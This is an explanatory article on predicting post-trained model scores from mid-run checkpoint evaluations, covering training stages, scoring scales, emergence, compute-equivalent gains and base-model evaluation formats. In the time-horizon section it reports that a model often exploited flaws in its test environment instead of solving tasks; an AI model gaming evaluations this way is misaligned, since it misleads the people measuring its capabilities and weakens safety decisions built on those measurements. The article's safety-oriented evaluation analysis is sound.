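# Correcting mid-run capability scores for the gains that post-training will add

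## What a mid-run score measures and why it needs correcting

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train one in stages over weeks or months, saving copies of the network's weights, called checkpoints, and testing many of them. A mid-run score is a test result from a checkpoint saved before the longest stage, pre-training, has finished. It is usually lower than the finished model's score because the checkpoint has not yet had the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools. A correction is a rule that predicts the finished model's score from the mid-run score. Developers want such a rule for planning and, increasingly, for safety, but how accurate it can be is an open question.

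### How a current model is made

Pre-training comes first and takes most of the time. The network processes trillions of tokens of web pages, books, papers and code. After each batch, a training program adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Most of a model's knowledge of facts, languages and programming comes from this stage. The result is a base model, which continues text.

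Midtraining is shorter than pretraining and uses a more selective mixture of mathematics, code, long documents and, lately, records of AI agents at work. The main change is in the data, since the network still learns by predicting tokens.

Post-training covers everything after that. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example prompts with good responses, and so learns to answer questions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and a second model learns to predict which one they prefer. Training then shifts the language model towards answers that the second model rates highly. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model attempts a maths or programming problem many times, a program rather than a human rater checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

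Two further gains come from scaffolds and inference-time compute, neither of which changes the model's weights. A scaffold is the program around a model that lets it run commands, read the results and act in many steps. Inference-time compute is computation spent on longer reasoning or repeated attempts. For example, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, ran the base model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. The model fixed 34% of them on a single attempt and 56% at least once in eight attempts.

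A pre-training checkpoint lacks all of these later stages and the rest of pre-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) shows how much happens after a mid-run score is taken, because it reports results for an open 32-billion-parameter model after every stage. Where many developers use human feedback, the Olmo 3 team used direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate rating model.

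| Olmo 3 32B after | Maths average, base-model tests | AIME 2025 (competition maths), post-training tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 48.4 | |
| Midtraining | 69.7 | |
| Long-document training | 61.4 | |
| Supervised fine-tuning | | 66.2 |
| Preference training | | 70.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | | 72.5 |
| Longer reinforcement learning | | 78.1 |

The team used different test suites for the base model and the post-trained model, so subtracting one set of scores from the other doesn't measure the gain from post-training. Scores also don't rise at every step, and training on long documents lowered the maths score by eight points. Everything up to the finished base model took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine.

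### Why a base model may not answer

A base model may respond to a question by writing more questions. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out that base models' training data contains lists of questions, and another question is a likely next line in such a list. *No Second Run* (2026) describes a stranger case in an early pilot version of 801-30B, an open model. When asked for a dinner recommendation, the model wrote a fixed multiple-choice quiz about whether a sentence makes sense, then solved it. The developers traced this behavior to a badly filtered batch of synthetic questions in the training data.

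An examiner would mark that response as a failure, but it doesn't show what the model does or doesn't know about dinner. Finding out requires elicitation, which means trying to get a model to show what it can do through prompting, tools or fine-tuning. Post-training does much of this as a by-product.

### The correction as a formula

In symbols the task looks easy:

predicted post-trained score = g(mid-run score)

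Here g is the correction. It has to cover both the gain from the checkpoint to the finished base model and the gain from that model to the post-trained model. The second gain is the base-to-post-trained gap.

Even the gain from a checkpoint to the finished base model depends on when in the training schedule the checkpoint was taken. Qin and colleagues tracked their own model's average score on a broad set of conventional tests. It rose by 0.25 points during the last third of general pre-training and by 2.31 points during the last third of the next stage, in which they lowered the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) and brought in better data.

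The simplest g for the base-to-post-trained gap adds a constant. Suppose someone had learned that constant from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which scored 34.23% on SWE-bench Verified as a base model and 49.40% after post-training, a gain of about 15 points. MiMo-V2.5, another model in Qin and colleagues' comparison, scored 37.70% as a base model, so the rule would predict roughly 53% after post-training. It actually scored 74%. The comparison is rough because the base models ran in an adapted scaffold and began from the opening steps of another model's run, while the post-trained models used the standard scaffold and began from scratch. Still, those differences probably don't explain all of the 21-point error.

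Fitting a better curve to the same base scores would not fully solve the problem. In *No Second Run*, the average base score stayed around 65 between 8.1 and 11.5 trillion tokens of pre-training. The developers also gave checkpoints from that stretch a short, fixed round of SFT, and the post-SFT scores rose from 70.5 for the earlier checkpoints to 72.9 for the later ones. They fine-tuned each checkpoint only once and used different tests before and after, so small differences mean little. But any g that uses only the base score would have predicted almost no change over those 3.4 trillion tokens. The post-training recipe also matters. The models in the last two rows of the Olmo 3 table share a base model, but their scores differ by almost six points because one had more reinforcement learning. A usable g must therefore take into account the task, the stage of training and the post-training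 to come.

### Why developers want a correction

Teams routinely use mid-run scores to decide whether a run is going well. A full pre-training run takes hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours, and most projects have the budget for only one, so a team that misreads a plateau in the scores may stop a good run or change a recipe that was working.

The safety use is more pressing, because a model may pass a dangerous level of ability before anyone has post-trained it, while its scores on ordinary tests still look harmless. Post-training can then bring the ability out in a fraction of the time that pre-training took. Developers already have to make safety decisions before a model is finished or released. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold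 in the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Whoever writes that documentation has to judge a model whose post-training is incomplete.

Some proposals would rest part of that judgement directly on base models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued for using perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, as a common metric across companies and a basis for shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own figures. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed them for the evaluation organisation METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's code, the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a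 year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

That is a striking change in base models, but it does not show what the post-trained models can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered with Anthropic's own curve and pointed out that pre-training loss (the same quantity on a logarithmic scale) does not depend on reinforcement learning. Loss is therefore easy to read at any checkpoint. For the same reason, someone who wants to know whether the finished model could break into a company network still has to infer the post-trained ability from the base reading, which is what g is meant for.

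### Three reasons for a low base score

If the ability is absent, no prompt can bring it out, and the post-trained model will fail too unless later training supplies what is missing. Ettinger and colleagues tested something close to this case with a midtraining mixture of 100 billion tokens that contained no mathematics, code or reasoning text. The resulting model averaged 27.5 on maths tests, compared with 57.3 for their final mixture at the same length. Most of the 30-point gap probably reflects mathematics that the first mixture never taught, but some may reflect the habit of working a problem out in writing, which the final mixture could also have taught.

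The ability may also be present but not shown. The best evidence comes from *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fixed the first two tokens of every response from the Olmo-3-7B base model. The first token was a full stop with two line breaks, and the second was the word "Okay". Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers changed no weights and gave no worked example. They also chose the opening without using the correct answers. From 20 openings that the model was already likely to produce, they took the one whose sampled answers on 30 training problems agreed with one another most. Extra length does not explain the gain, because some other openings produced about twice as much text and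 did worse than no fixed opening. Reinforcement learning had made this opening much more likely, so a large part of its benefit here seems to have come from changing how responses began.

It is less clear how far that carries over. On a coding test, the best opening for another model, Qwen3-14B, made little difference. The reinforcement learning in the comparison also started from the base model without SFT, so full post-training could exceed 75%.

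Lastly, the test may fail to measure an ability the model has. Ettinger and colleagues found an example when they tested instruction data for midtraining. A model trained on data containing the special tokens that mark chat turns scored 0 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, while a model trained without those tokens scored 49.43. The first model printed the tokens in its responses, so the scoring program could no longer find the answers. When the team wrote the same chat layout in ordinary text, the score was 46.02. The format of the prompt can also cause problems. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that a small base model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, produces gibberish when its prompts are in chat format. Tasks that are too hard also hide real differences between models, because every model scores near zero.

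A single score can mix these causes. On a random 100 of the SWE-bench tasks, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 4.33% when it had to write its actions in JSON, a strict data format, and 33% when it could use a looser mixture of Markdown and XML. After the post-training described above, it solved 49.40% of the full set. So most of the gap between 4% and 49% came from the format, and a better test recovers that part without any training. About 15 points more came with post-training, and about half the tasks remained unsolved. A correction would have to multiply the JSON score by about eleven, but the score in the looser format by only about one and a half. Since the model is the same in both cases, it makes sense to repair the test before fitting a correction.

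### "Base" is no longer a fixed starting point

*Position* (2025), a critique of reasoning tests on base models, uses "base" only for models that have had pre-training and no post-training. This definition still works in principle, but the distinction is less clear now that earlier stages include much of what used to be added in post-training. Midtraining is the main cause. The term "midtraining" reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024 (*OctoThinker*, 2025). *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and that midtraining data often includes text in instruction format.

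Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and reasoning traces into midtraining. In a comparison of two mixtures of equal size, adding them raised the average base score from 48.8 to 50.7 and the maths score from 43.1 to 48.7, before any post-training. Agent records are also being used earlier in training. They make up a tenth of the midtraining mixture for NVIDIA's models that Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) published in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*. 801-30B and *IQuest-Q1* (2026) also use them before post-training.

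Post-training can therefore add quite different amounts to two models that are both called "base". A correction fitted on older models, which saw large amounts of instruction data only at SFT, may add gains that a 2026 base model already has. The correction could also be too small. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) found that a model with agent data in its pre-training reached a higher level in later reinforcement learning than one without, so early exposure can raise the final score as well as the starting one. A mid-run score should at least be reported with the training stages and kinds of data the checkpoint has been through. For Olmo 3 32B, maths scores before and after midtraining differ by 21 points, and people could reasonably call either checkpoint a base model.

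## Choosing what to predict and the scale on which to express the gap

"Post-trained" is as loose a term as "base". Developers can post-train a checkpoint in a day or over several weeks, and other people may keep improving it long after release. Anyone who fits a correction must decide which later version's score to predict, and on what scale to express the gap between that score and the mid-run score.

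### Which later version to predict

The nearest target is the same checkpoint's score after light fine-tuning, a short and fixed round of SFT. A correction aimed at this score does not account for the remaining pre-training. The team can check the prediction within days by running the fine-tuning, which makes this a convenient target for comparing checkpoints. The score still depends on the SFT recipe. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compares two kinds of SFT on small models trained on records of a game. One used only the correct moves, and the other put written reasoning before them. In the larger models, training on moves alone added less and less to the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts. SFT with reasoning did better, especially on the harder puzzles. Two teams that both report a score "after light fine-tuning" may therefore be predicting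 different things.

For product planning, the score to predict is that of the released model, after every later stage of training. For Olmo 3 32B, a correction that covered gains only through SFT would have underestimated the released model's AIME 2025 score by 12 points.

Which problems a model gains on may depend more on the starting model than on the developer's post-training recipe. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) evaluated eighteen post-training runs from two starting models on up to 1,532 competition maths problems. Runs from the same starting model largely agreed on which rarely solved problems would improve, but the correlation across the two starting models was only 0.25. An earlier run therefore helps predict another run on the same weights, but is much less useful for predicting which problems a new model will gain on. Signals available before training, such as the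 base model's own pass rate, explained 30% of the explainable variation in gains for one model and 24% for the other. Both models had only 1.5 billion parameters, and one had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, so these figures may not carry over to a large pre-training checkpoint.

For safety, the relevant target is often the best version that anyone could build from the weights a year later, because a developer can't recall weights once they have been published or stolen. On a set of agent tasks, METR measured 5±2% for the GPT-4 base model, 30±6% for the version OpenAI released in June 2023, and 38±6% after METR's own work on tools, prompts and selection among actions. A correction aimed at the released model would add 25 points to the base score, while one aimed at METR's version would add 33. METR expected that there was still substantial room for improvement.

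Much of this headroom may exist before post-training starts. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures how complex an adaptation must be for a model to reach a given score. For SmolLM3 3B and Olmo3 7B, pre-training greatly raised the scores that an adaptation could reach on school maths and on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Post-training raised them somewhat further, but it mainly made high scores reachable with far simpler adaptations. The developers of both models had included training data for both tests in post-training, which could explain part of the effect. If the result holds more widely, post-training changes the score a model shows much more than it changes the best score someone could get from the weights.

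Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated something close to this best score from data. They collected results for thousands of post-trained models and fitted a curve that should lie above 98% of the scores at each level of pre-training compute:

attainable score = y₀ + L × σ(a + bz)

Here z is the base 10 logarithm of the compute, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the S-shaped logistic function, and the other letters are fitted numbers. At 10²⁴ operations the curve gives 83% on IFEval and 54% on the hardest level of the MATH competition problems. When the researchers fitted the curve to older models and checked it on newer ones, it held up well on four of six tests, where the share of scores below it stayed within two points of 98%.

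In a related model of theirs, the attainable MATH score for a 13-billion-parameter model rises from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. Newer base models account for some of that rise, so it doesn't measure what later work can add to fixed weights. But it does suggest that a correction for the following year's gains, fitted to past models, is more likely to be too small on maths than on tests where the attainable score has barely changed.

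### Points, ratios and log-odds

Let p₀ be the base score and p₁ the post-trained score, both as fractions. Three common ways of writing the gap are:

- percentage points: 100 × (p₁ − p₀)
- ratio: p₁ / p₀
- log-odds: ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)]

Percentage points are easy to interpret, since a gain of 25 points means 25 more tasks solved in every hundred. A ratio is useful when successes are rare, because someone may care mainly that success has become six times as likely. Log-odds are less intuitive, but they have no upper or lower limit, so adding a constant never gives an impossible score.

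OpenAI's post-training raised GPT-4's score from 5% to 30%, which is 25 points, a ratio of 6, or 2.10 in log-odds. The further rise from 30% to 38% is 8 points, a ratio of 1.27, or 0.36 in log-odds. OpenAI's post-training therefore accounts for 76% of the total improvement in points but 85% in log-odds.

The ratio is also the least certain of these figures. The base score could be anywhere from 3% to 7% and the later one from 24% to 36%, so the ratio could be anywhere from 24/7 = 3.4 to 36/3 = 12. The same extremes give a gap of 17 to 33 points, or 1.4 to 2.9 in log-odds. These ranges are wider than a 95% interval, because both errors are unlikely to be that large and in opposite directions. The ratio's range is lopsided because it is calculated by dividing by a small base score. On a test of 200 tasks, a base model that solves two scores 1%, and a post-trained score of 30% is 30 times as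 high. If the base model had solved only one task, the ratio would be 60, and if it had solved none, the ratio would be undefined.

Suppose now that someone learns the gap from GPT-4 and applies it to other models.

| Base score | Prediction from +25 points | Prediction from ×6 | Prediction from +2.10 log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 6% | 8% |
| 5% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 20% | 45% | 120% | 67% |
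| 50% | 75% | 300% | 89% |
| 90% | 115% | 540% | 99% |

The ratio gives a predicted score above 100% once the base score passes 17%. A gap in points can also push the prediction over 100%, and it understates gains near the ceiling. A rise from 50% to 59% and a rise from 90% to 99% are both 9 points, but the second cuts failures by 90%. In log-odds, the two rises are 0.36 and 2.40.

The choice of scale matters much less in the middle of the range. Adding the constant number of points learned from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B gives a prediction of about 53% for MiMo-V2.5, which is 21 points too low. Expressing the gap in log-odds also gives 53%, and expressing it as a ratio gives 54%. No change of scale corrects the error, because the two models gained different amounts.

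Log-odds are infinite at scores of 0% and 100%. A common fix is to add half a success and half a failure before taking the logarithm, but the result then depends on the number of tasks in the test. No successes in 100 tasks becomes −5.30, and no successes in 500 becomes −6.91. The gap to a post-trained score of 30% would be 4.5 on the first test and 6.1 on the second, even though both base scores are zero.

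The other weakness is that a benchmark score averages over tasks of different difficulty. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third. A model that scores 50% may be close to solving the tasks it fails or far from it, but the +2.10 rule predicts 89% in both cases. Fitting log-odds task by task would avoid this, but would require many more attempts per task.

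### Removing the part that comes from guessing

Multiple-choice tests have a floor well above zero. If a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest, with a chance c of guessing right, its expected score is p = k + (1 − k)c. Solving for k gives the adjusted score:

k = (p − c)/(1 − c)

With four options, c is 0.25, so a base score of 40% becomes 20% and a post-trained score of 70% becomes 60%. The gap grows from 30 points to 40, and the ratio from 1.75 to 3. The adjustment matters most for ratios and log-odds, because it moves the score for no knowledge down to zero, where it should be on those scales.

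Adjusting for guessing also magnifies noise. On 100 questions, a model that only guesses will usually score between 17% and 33%, or between −11% and +11% after adjustment, and negative values have no log-odds. The formula also assumes that a model either can identify the correct answer or picks at random, which ignores partial knowledge. A model that can always rule out two of the four options, but can never identify the correct one for certain, scores 50% and gets an adjusted score of 33%. Base models may also favour one letter whatever the question, and their score then depends partly on how often that letter is correct.

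### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

Pass/fail scoring causes a different problem when scores are near zero. Researchers noticed that large models could do some tasks, such as adding four-digit numbers, on which smaller models scored almost nothing, and they called these abilities emergent. If post-trained abilities appear without warning, a mid-run score can't predict them. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of the reported jumps come from how researchers score the answers.

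The argument starts from the loss per token, which tends to fall smoothly as models grow. For a model with N parameters, and constants c > 0 and α < 0, suppose that

loss = (N/c)^α

The probability of getting one token right is then exp(−loss), which also changes smoothly. But an exact-match metric gives credit only if all L tokens of the answer are right. If errors are independent, this means

accuracy ≈ (probability of getting one token right)^L

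If an answer is ten tokens long and the probability of getting each token right rises from 0.5 to 0.7, exact-match accuracy rises from 0.1% to 2.8%, which a short test could easily miss. An equal rise, to 0.9, makes accuracy jump to 35%. Counting wrong tokens instead shows steady progress, because the expected number falls from five to three to one.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens in the same outputs, the jumps became smooth curves. Generating more test questions also revealed that the smaller models scored above chance even under exact match. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had listed by hand appeared under one of two metrics: exact match, or a multiple-choice grade that gives credit only when the correct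 option has the highest probability. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps under the multiple-choice grade disappeared under the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the truth.

The formula makes the gap for GPT-4 look smaller. If each agent task took ten independent steps, raising the task success rate from 5% to 30% would require raising the success rate per step only from 74% to 89%. This is an illustration rather than an estimate, because real steps aren't independent and agents can notice and repair mistakes.

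The main reply is *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024). Its evidence is especially relevant to mid-run scores because it comes from checkpoints within training runs. On MMLU and C-Eval, two collections of multiple-choice exam questions, Du and colleagues plotted accuracy, the probability of the correct answer, and the Brier score against pre-training loss. All three measures, including the two continuous ones, stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain value and then improved.

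The two results are compatible. Schaeffer and colleagues mostly compared finished models of different sizes and asked whether a different metric would smooth the curve. Du and colleagues found tests on which changing the metric doesn't smooth it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, also concludes that continuous metrics smooth some jumps and leave others. The jumps that remain include cases where training runs that differ only in random seed end up in two separate groups. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the case for continuous measures and still reports discontinuous behaviour in small models.

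Partial credit and more test questions are therefore worth adding to a mid-run evaluation, because they can reveal progress that a score of zero hides. But a flat line on a continuous metric is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because the checkpoint may not yet have reached the turning point. Continuous metrics also don't replace pass/fail results. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Schaeffer and colleagues don't argue that researchers should stop using discontinuous metrics. An attempt to break into a network fails if only nine of the ten steps succeed, so the risk depends on how often all ten succeed.

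### Bits per byte

The smoothest measure of a base model involves no task at all. For a text of B bytes,

bits per byte = −(1/B) × Σ log₂ P(each token, given the tokens before it)

Dividing a model's total loss on a text by the number of bytes makes models with different vocabularies comparable. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte text into 250 tokens with an average loss of 2.0 (in natural logarithms), and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 2.5. Their perplexities per token are 7.4 and 12.2, which makes the second model look much worse. But both models have a loss of 0.72 bits per byte, because they assign the same probability to the text as a whole.

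Bits per byte changes smoothly enough to show small amounts of progress, and it works as an input to a correction. It doesn't work as a scale for the gap, because post-training can raise a model's maths and programming scores while making it worse at predicting ordinary web text, as it pushes the model towards the style of an assistant. The gap in bits per byte would then have the wrong sign. A correction that starts from bits per byte also has to convert them into a success rate, and the conversion differs from task to task.

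### Rank

Sometimes a team only needs to know which of several checkpoints will be best after post-training. It can then ignore the size of the gap and compare the order before and after. For n models, with d the difference between a model's two ranks and no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

If two adjacent checkpoints out of five swap ranks and the other three keep theirs, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. Switching from points to log-odds doesn't change ρ, because it preserves the order of the scores.

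There is encouraging evidence that checkpoints keep their order. The game experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, mentioned above, cover ten model sizes and eleven compute budgets, the largest a thousand times the smallest. For a given model size, checkpoints that were stronger before SFT were consistently stronger after it. However, the experiments used the same kind of training data and fine-tuning throughout, so this evidence applies less directly to developers who change their data mixture during a run.

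Rank can't show whether a model will cross a danger threshold. MiMo-V2.5 was ahead of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B both before and after post-training, so the ranks predicted the order correctly, but they didn't show that the lead would grow from 3.5 points to almost 25. Ranks are also close to random when every checkpoint scores near zero.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten points on a maths test and ten points on a knowledge test may represent very different amounts of progress. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes a common unit, compute-equivalent gain. This is the ratio C′/C, where C is the compute used to train a model that then receives an enhancement, and C′ is the estimated training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the same score. A gain of 5 means that the enhancement raised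 the score as much as multiplying the training compute by five would.

They sorted the enhancements in the literature into five types and estimated the gains and costs of each. Their term "post-training enhancement" covers more than post-training, since it includes prompts and scaffolds, which don't change the weights.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, as share of training compute | Cost of use |
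|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, fine-tuned to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 on facts, maths and dates; no significant gain in translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought, which asks for step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches over possible actions | More than 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
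| Choosing among solutions | A second model picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science tests; more than 67 on maths tests | About 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning usually used less than 1% of the original training compute, though the scientific text in the last row took more. The closest case to a base-to-post-trained gap was InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3 with SFT and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Davidson and colleagues put its gain at more than 3,900 for following instructions and more than 130 on a few other language tests, with no gain on many others. The first figure is based on human raters' preferences, which the training directly targeted.

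Davidson and colleagues estimated gains from published results rather than new experiments. In some cases they found a small enhanced model that had beaten a larger plain one, which gives a lower limit on the gain. In others they drew a line through very few points. For example, one team trained its solution-picking model on human judgements of each reasoning step, which raised the score by 8 points. A model with about 200 times the compute had scored 20 points higher, so the gain was equivalent to multiplying compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8. If the extra compute had added only 4 points, the same 8-point improvement would have counted as a gain of 200^(8/4) = 40,000. A very large gain may therefore mean that extra compute does little to raise scores on that test.

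Several other problems push the figures up. Researchers tend to publish on tests where their method does well. The largest model in the chain-of-thought comparison was trained on too little data for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was. Davidson and colleagues got much lower estimates for the same technique with newer models. They had little confidence in individual figures, but thought that together they showed cheap enhancements improving performance as much as ten or a hundred times more pre-training would. That seems a fair reading for the tests and models of 2023, but it doesn't provide a number to use in a correction.

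A later estimate covers reasoning training, which has since become a large part of post-training. In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI fitted a logistic curve of test scores against pre-training compute for OpenAI's models and used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, its likely reasoning-trained successor. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much. Across several tests and pairs of models, including Anthropic's, the multiplier ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of 10. The pairings were partly guesswork because neither company had confirmed which models shared a base. The reasoning models also wrote far more text before answering, and for the Claude models, Epoch AI attributed roughly half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to this extra inference-time compute and half to the training.

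Such a figure can be used as a correction by multiplying the checkpoint's compute by the gain and reading the predicted score off the curve for base models. If that curve rises 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute, a gain of 10 adds 10 points, and the range of gains from 1 to 100 adds anywhere from 0 to 20. The method fails on agentic tasks because the curve for base models is nearly flat at zero. Davidson and colleagues declined to estimate gains for many agents for this reason. Their definition also assumes that the plain model got the best possible training for its compute, which isn't true of a mid-run checkpoint, since the learning rate is still high and the best data may be yet to come.

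Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retrained small models with and without particular pre-training improvements. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but the measured combined gain was 7.9. They also found that the advantage of the transformer, the design behind current language models, over an older design grew from 7.9 to 29 for lower target losses. They didn't study post-training, but Davidson and colleagues suspected that its gains would overlap in a similar way. Multiplying separate gains for SFT, tools and reasoning will probably overestimate their combined gain, and a gain measured on a small model may be too high or too low for a large one.

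### The length of task a model can complete

METR's time horizon expresses ability in hours of human work. METR (2026) fits the following curve to each model's results on about 230 tasks, mostly in software:

probability of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and β is how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The fitted h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. For any other success rate p, the horizon is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model works.

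Because the curve is a straight line in log-odds, a gap in log-odds is easy to convert to a gap in horizon. If post-training raises the log-odds of every task by δ and leaves β unchanged, it multiplies the horizon by e^(δ/β). GPT-4's gain of 2.10 would multiply the horizon by about 8 if β were 1 and by about 33 if β were 0.6, so a modest error in the slope β makes a large difference to the gap in hours.

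The slope is sensitive to failures on easy tasks, which are expected from a base model that sometimes gets the format wrong. When METR replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Without those failures the fitted curve was steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length, while the 80% horizon almost doubled. Post-training that fixes careless mistakes could similarly hold down the 50% horizon while making the model more useful.

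The scale is also least reliable for the most capable models. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the rest were estimates. In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, which often exploited flaws in the test environment instead of solving the task. Counting those attempts as failures gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

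Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the method in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new version adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks should help at the top of the scale, but not with base models at the bottom, where a checkpoint may fail even tasks that take a person a minute. It makes more sense for a mid-run correction to predict success rates on tasks of known length and convert them into hours only at the end.

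## Getting a base-model score that does not depend on prompt or answer format

The answer format can distort a base model's score on question benchmarks, just as JSON did on SWE-bench. The score also depends on the rest of the evaluation protocol, which includes the wording of the prompt, the number of solved examples in it and the grading method.

### One question, four ways of scoring it

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) proposed a standard for testing base models. One of its examples is a question about what Earth's core mainly consists of, taken from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The options are A. basalt, B. iron, C. magma and D. quartz.

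One way to score it is by the likelihood of each full answer. The prompt contains the question but no options. A program puts each option in turn after the word "Answer:" and reads off the probability that the model assigns to it. Researchers call this the cloze format. Suppose a checkpoint gives these invented probabilities:

| Option | Probability after the question | Log-probability per character | Probability without the question | Ratio of the two probabilities |
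|---|---|---|---|---|
| basalt | 0.02 | −0.56 | 0.0004 | 50 |
| iron | 0.10 | −0.46 | 0.0010 | 100 |
| magma | 0.07 | −0.44 | 0.0008 | 88 |
| quartz | 0.01 | −0.66 | 0.0004 | 25 |

Iron, the correct answer, has the highest raw probability. But raw probability tends to favour short answers, so many evaluators divide its logarithm by the number of characters (here counting the space before the word), which gives magma the highest score. Dividing the raw probability instead by the probability of the same word without the question corrects for how rare the word is in general, and iron again gets the highest score.

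The choice of method matters less over a whole test. Gu and colleagues compared these three methods, and a fourth that divides by the number of tokens, on 15 base models and ten tests. Dividing by characters did best for 13 of the 15 models on ARC-Easy, while the ratio did best for all 15 on another science test, OpenBookQA. When all models used the same method on a given test, their scores were on average at most about a point lower than with each model's best method.

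A second approach lists the options with their letters and compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". An early checkpoint may not have learned that the letters stand for the options. If it always picks "A", it gets every item with a different correct answer wrong.

In few-shot generation, the prompt starts with several solved questions that all end in the same way, such as "The answer is (C)." The model then continues the text, and a program extracts the letter. Base models are good at continuing a pattern, so a checkpoint that has learned the fact will probably write "B". It may then generate another question and answer, so the program has to stop at the first answer.

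Zero-shot generation gives the model an instruction and no examples. The checkpoint might write that the core is mostly iron with some nickel. This is true, but a program that looks for "B" marks it wrong because it doesn't include the answer letter.

### Which method suits which checkpoint

The best method changes during training. When Gu and colleagues tracked OLMo-7B-0424 through pre-training, its MMLU score in the letter format stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, although its cloze score had started rising earlier. Later the cloze score levelled off and the letter score overtook it. A team that used only the letter format would have seen what looked like a sudden gain in knowledge at 400 billion tokens, when the model had mostly learned to answer in that format.

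The cloze format underestimates strong models. Llama3-70B scored 69.0% on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, in the cloze format and 93.7% when it answered with a letter. In the cloze format the model can't compare the options, and an option such as "none of the above" makes no sense. Gu and colleagues therefore run both formats and keep the higher score. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a later model in the same series, follows the same rule.

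Before this standard, published scores often mixed the two formats under the same benchmark name. On a public leaderboard that used cloze, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B looked nearly equal on ARC-Challenge, at 59.4% and 60.2%. Meta reported 67.6% and 78.6% for the same two models using the answer-letter format.

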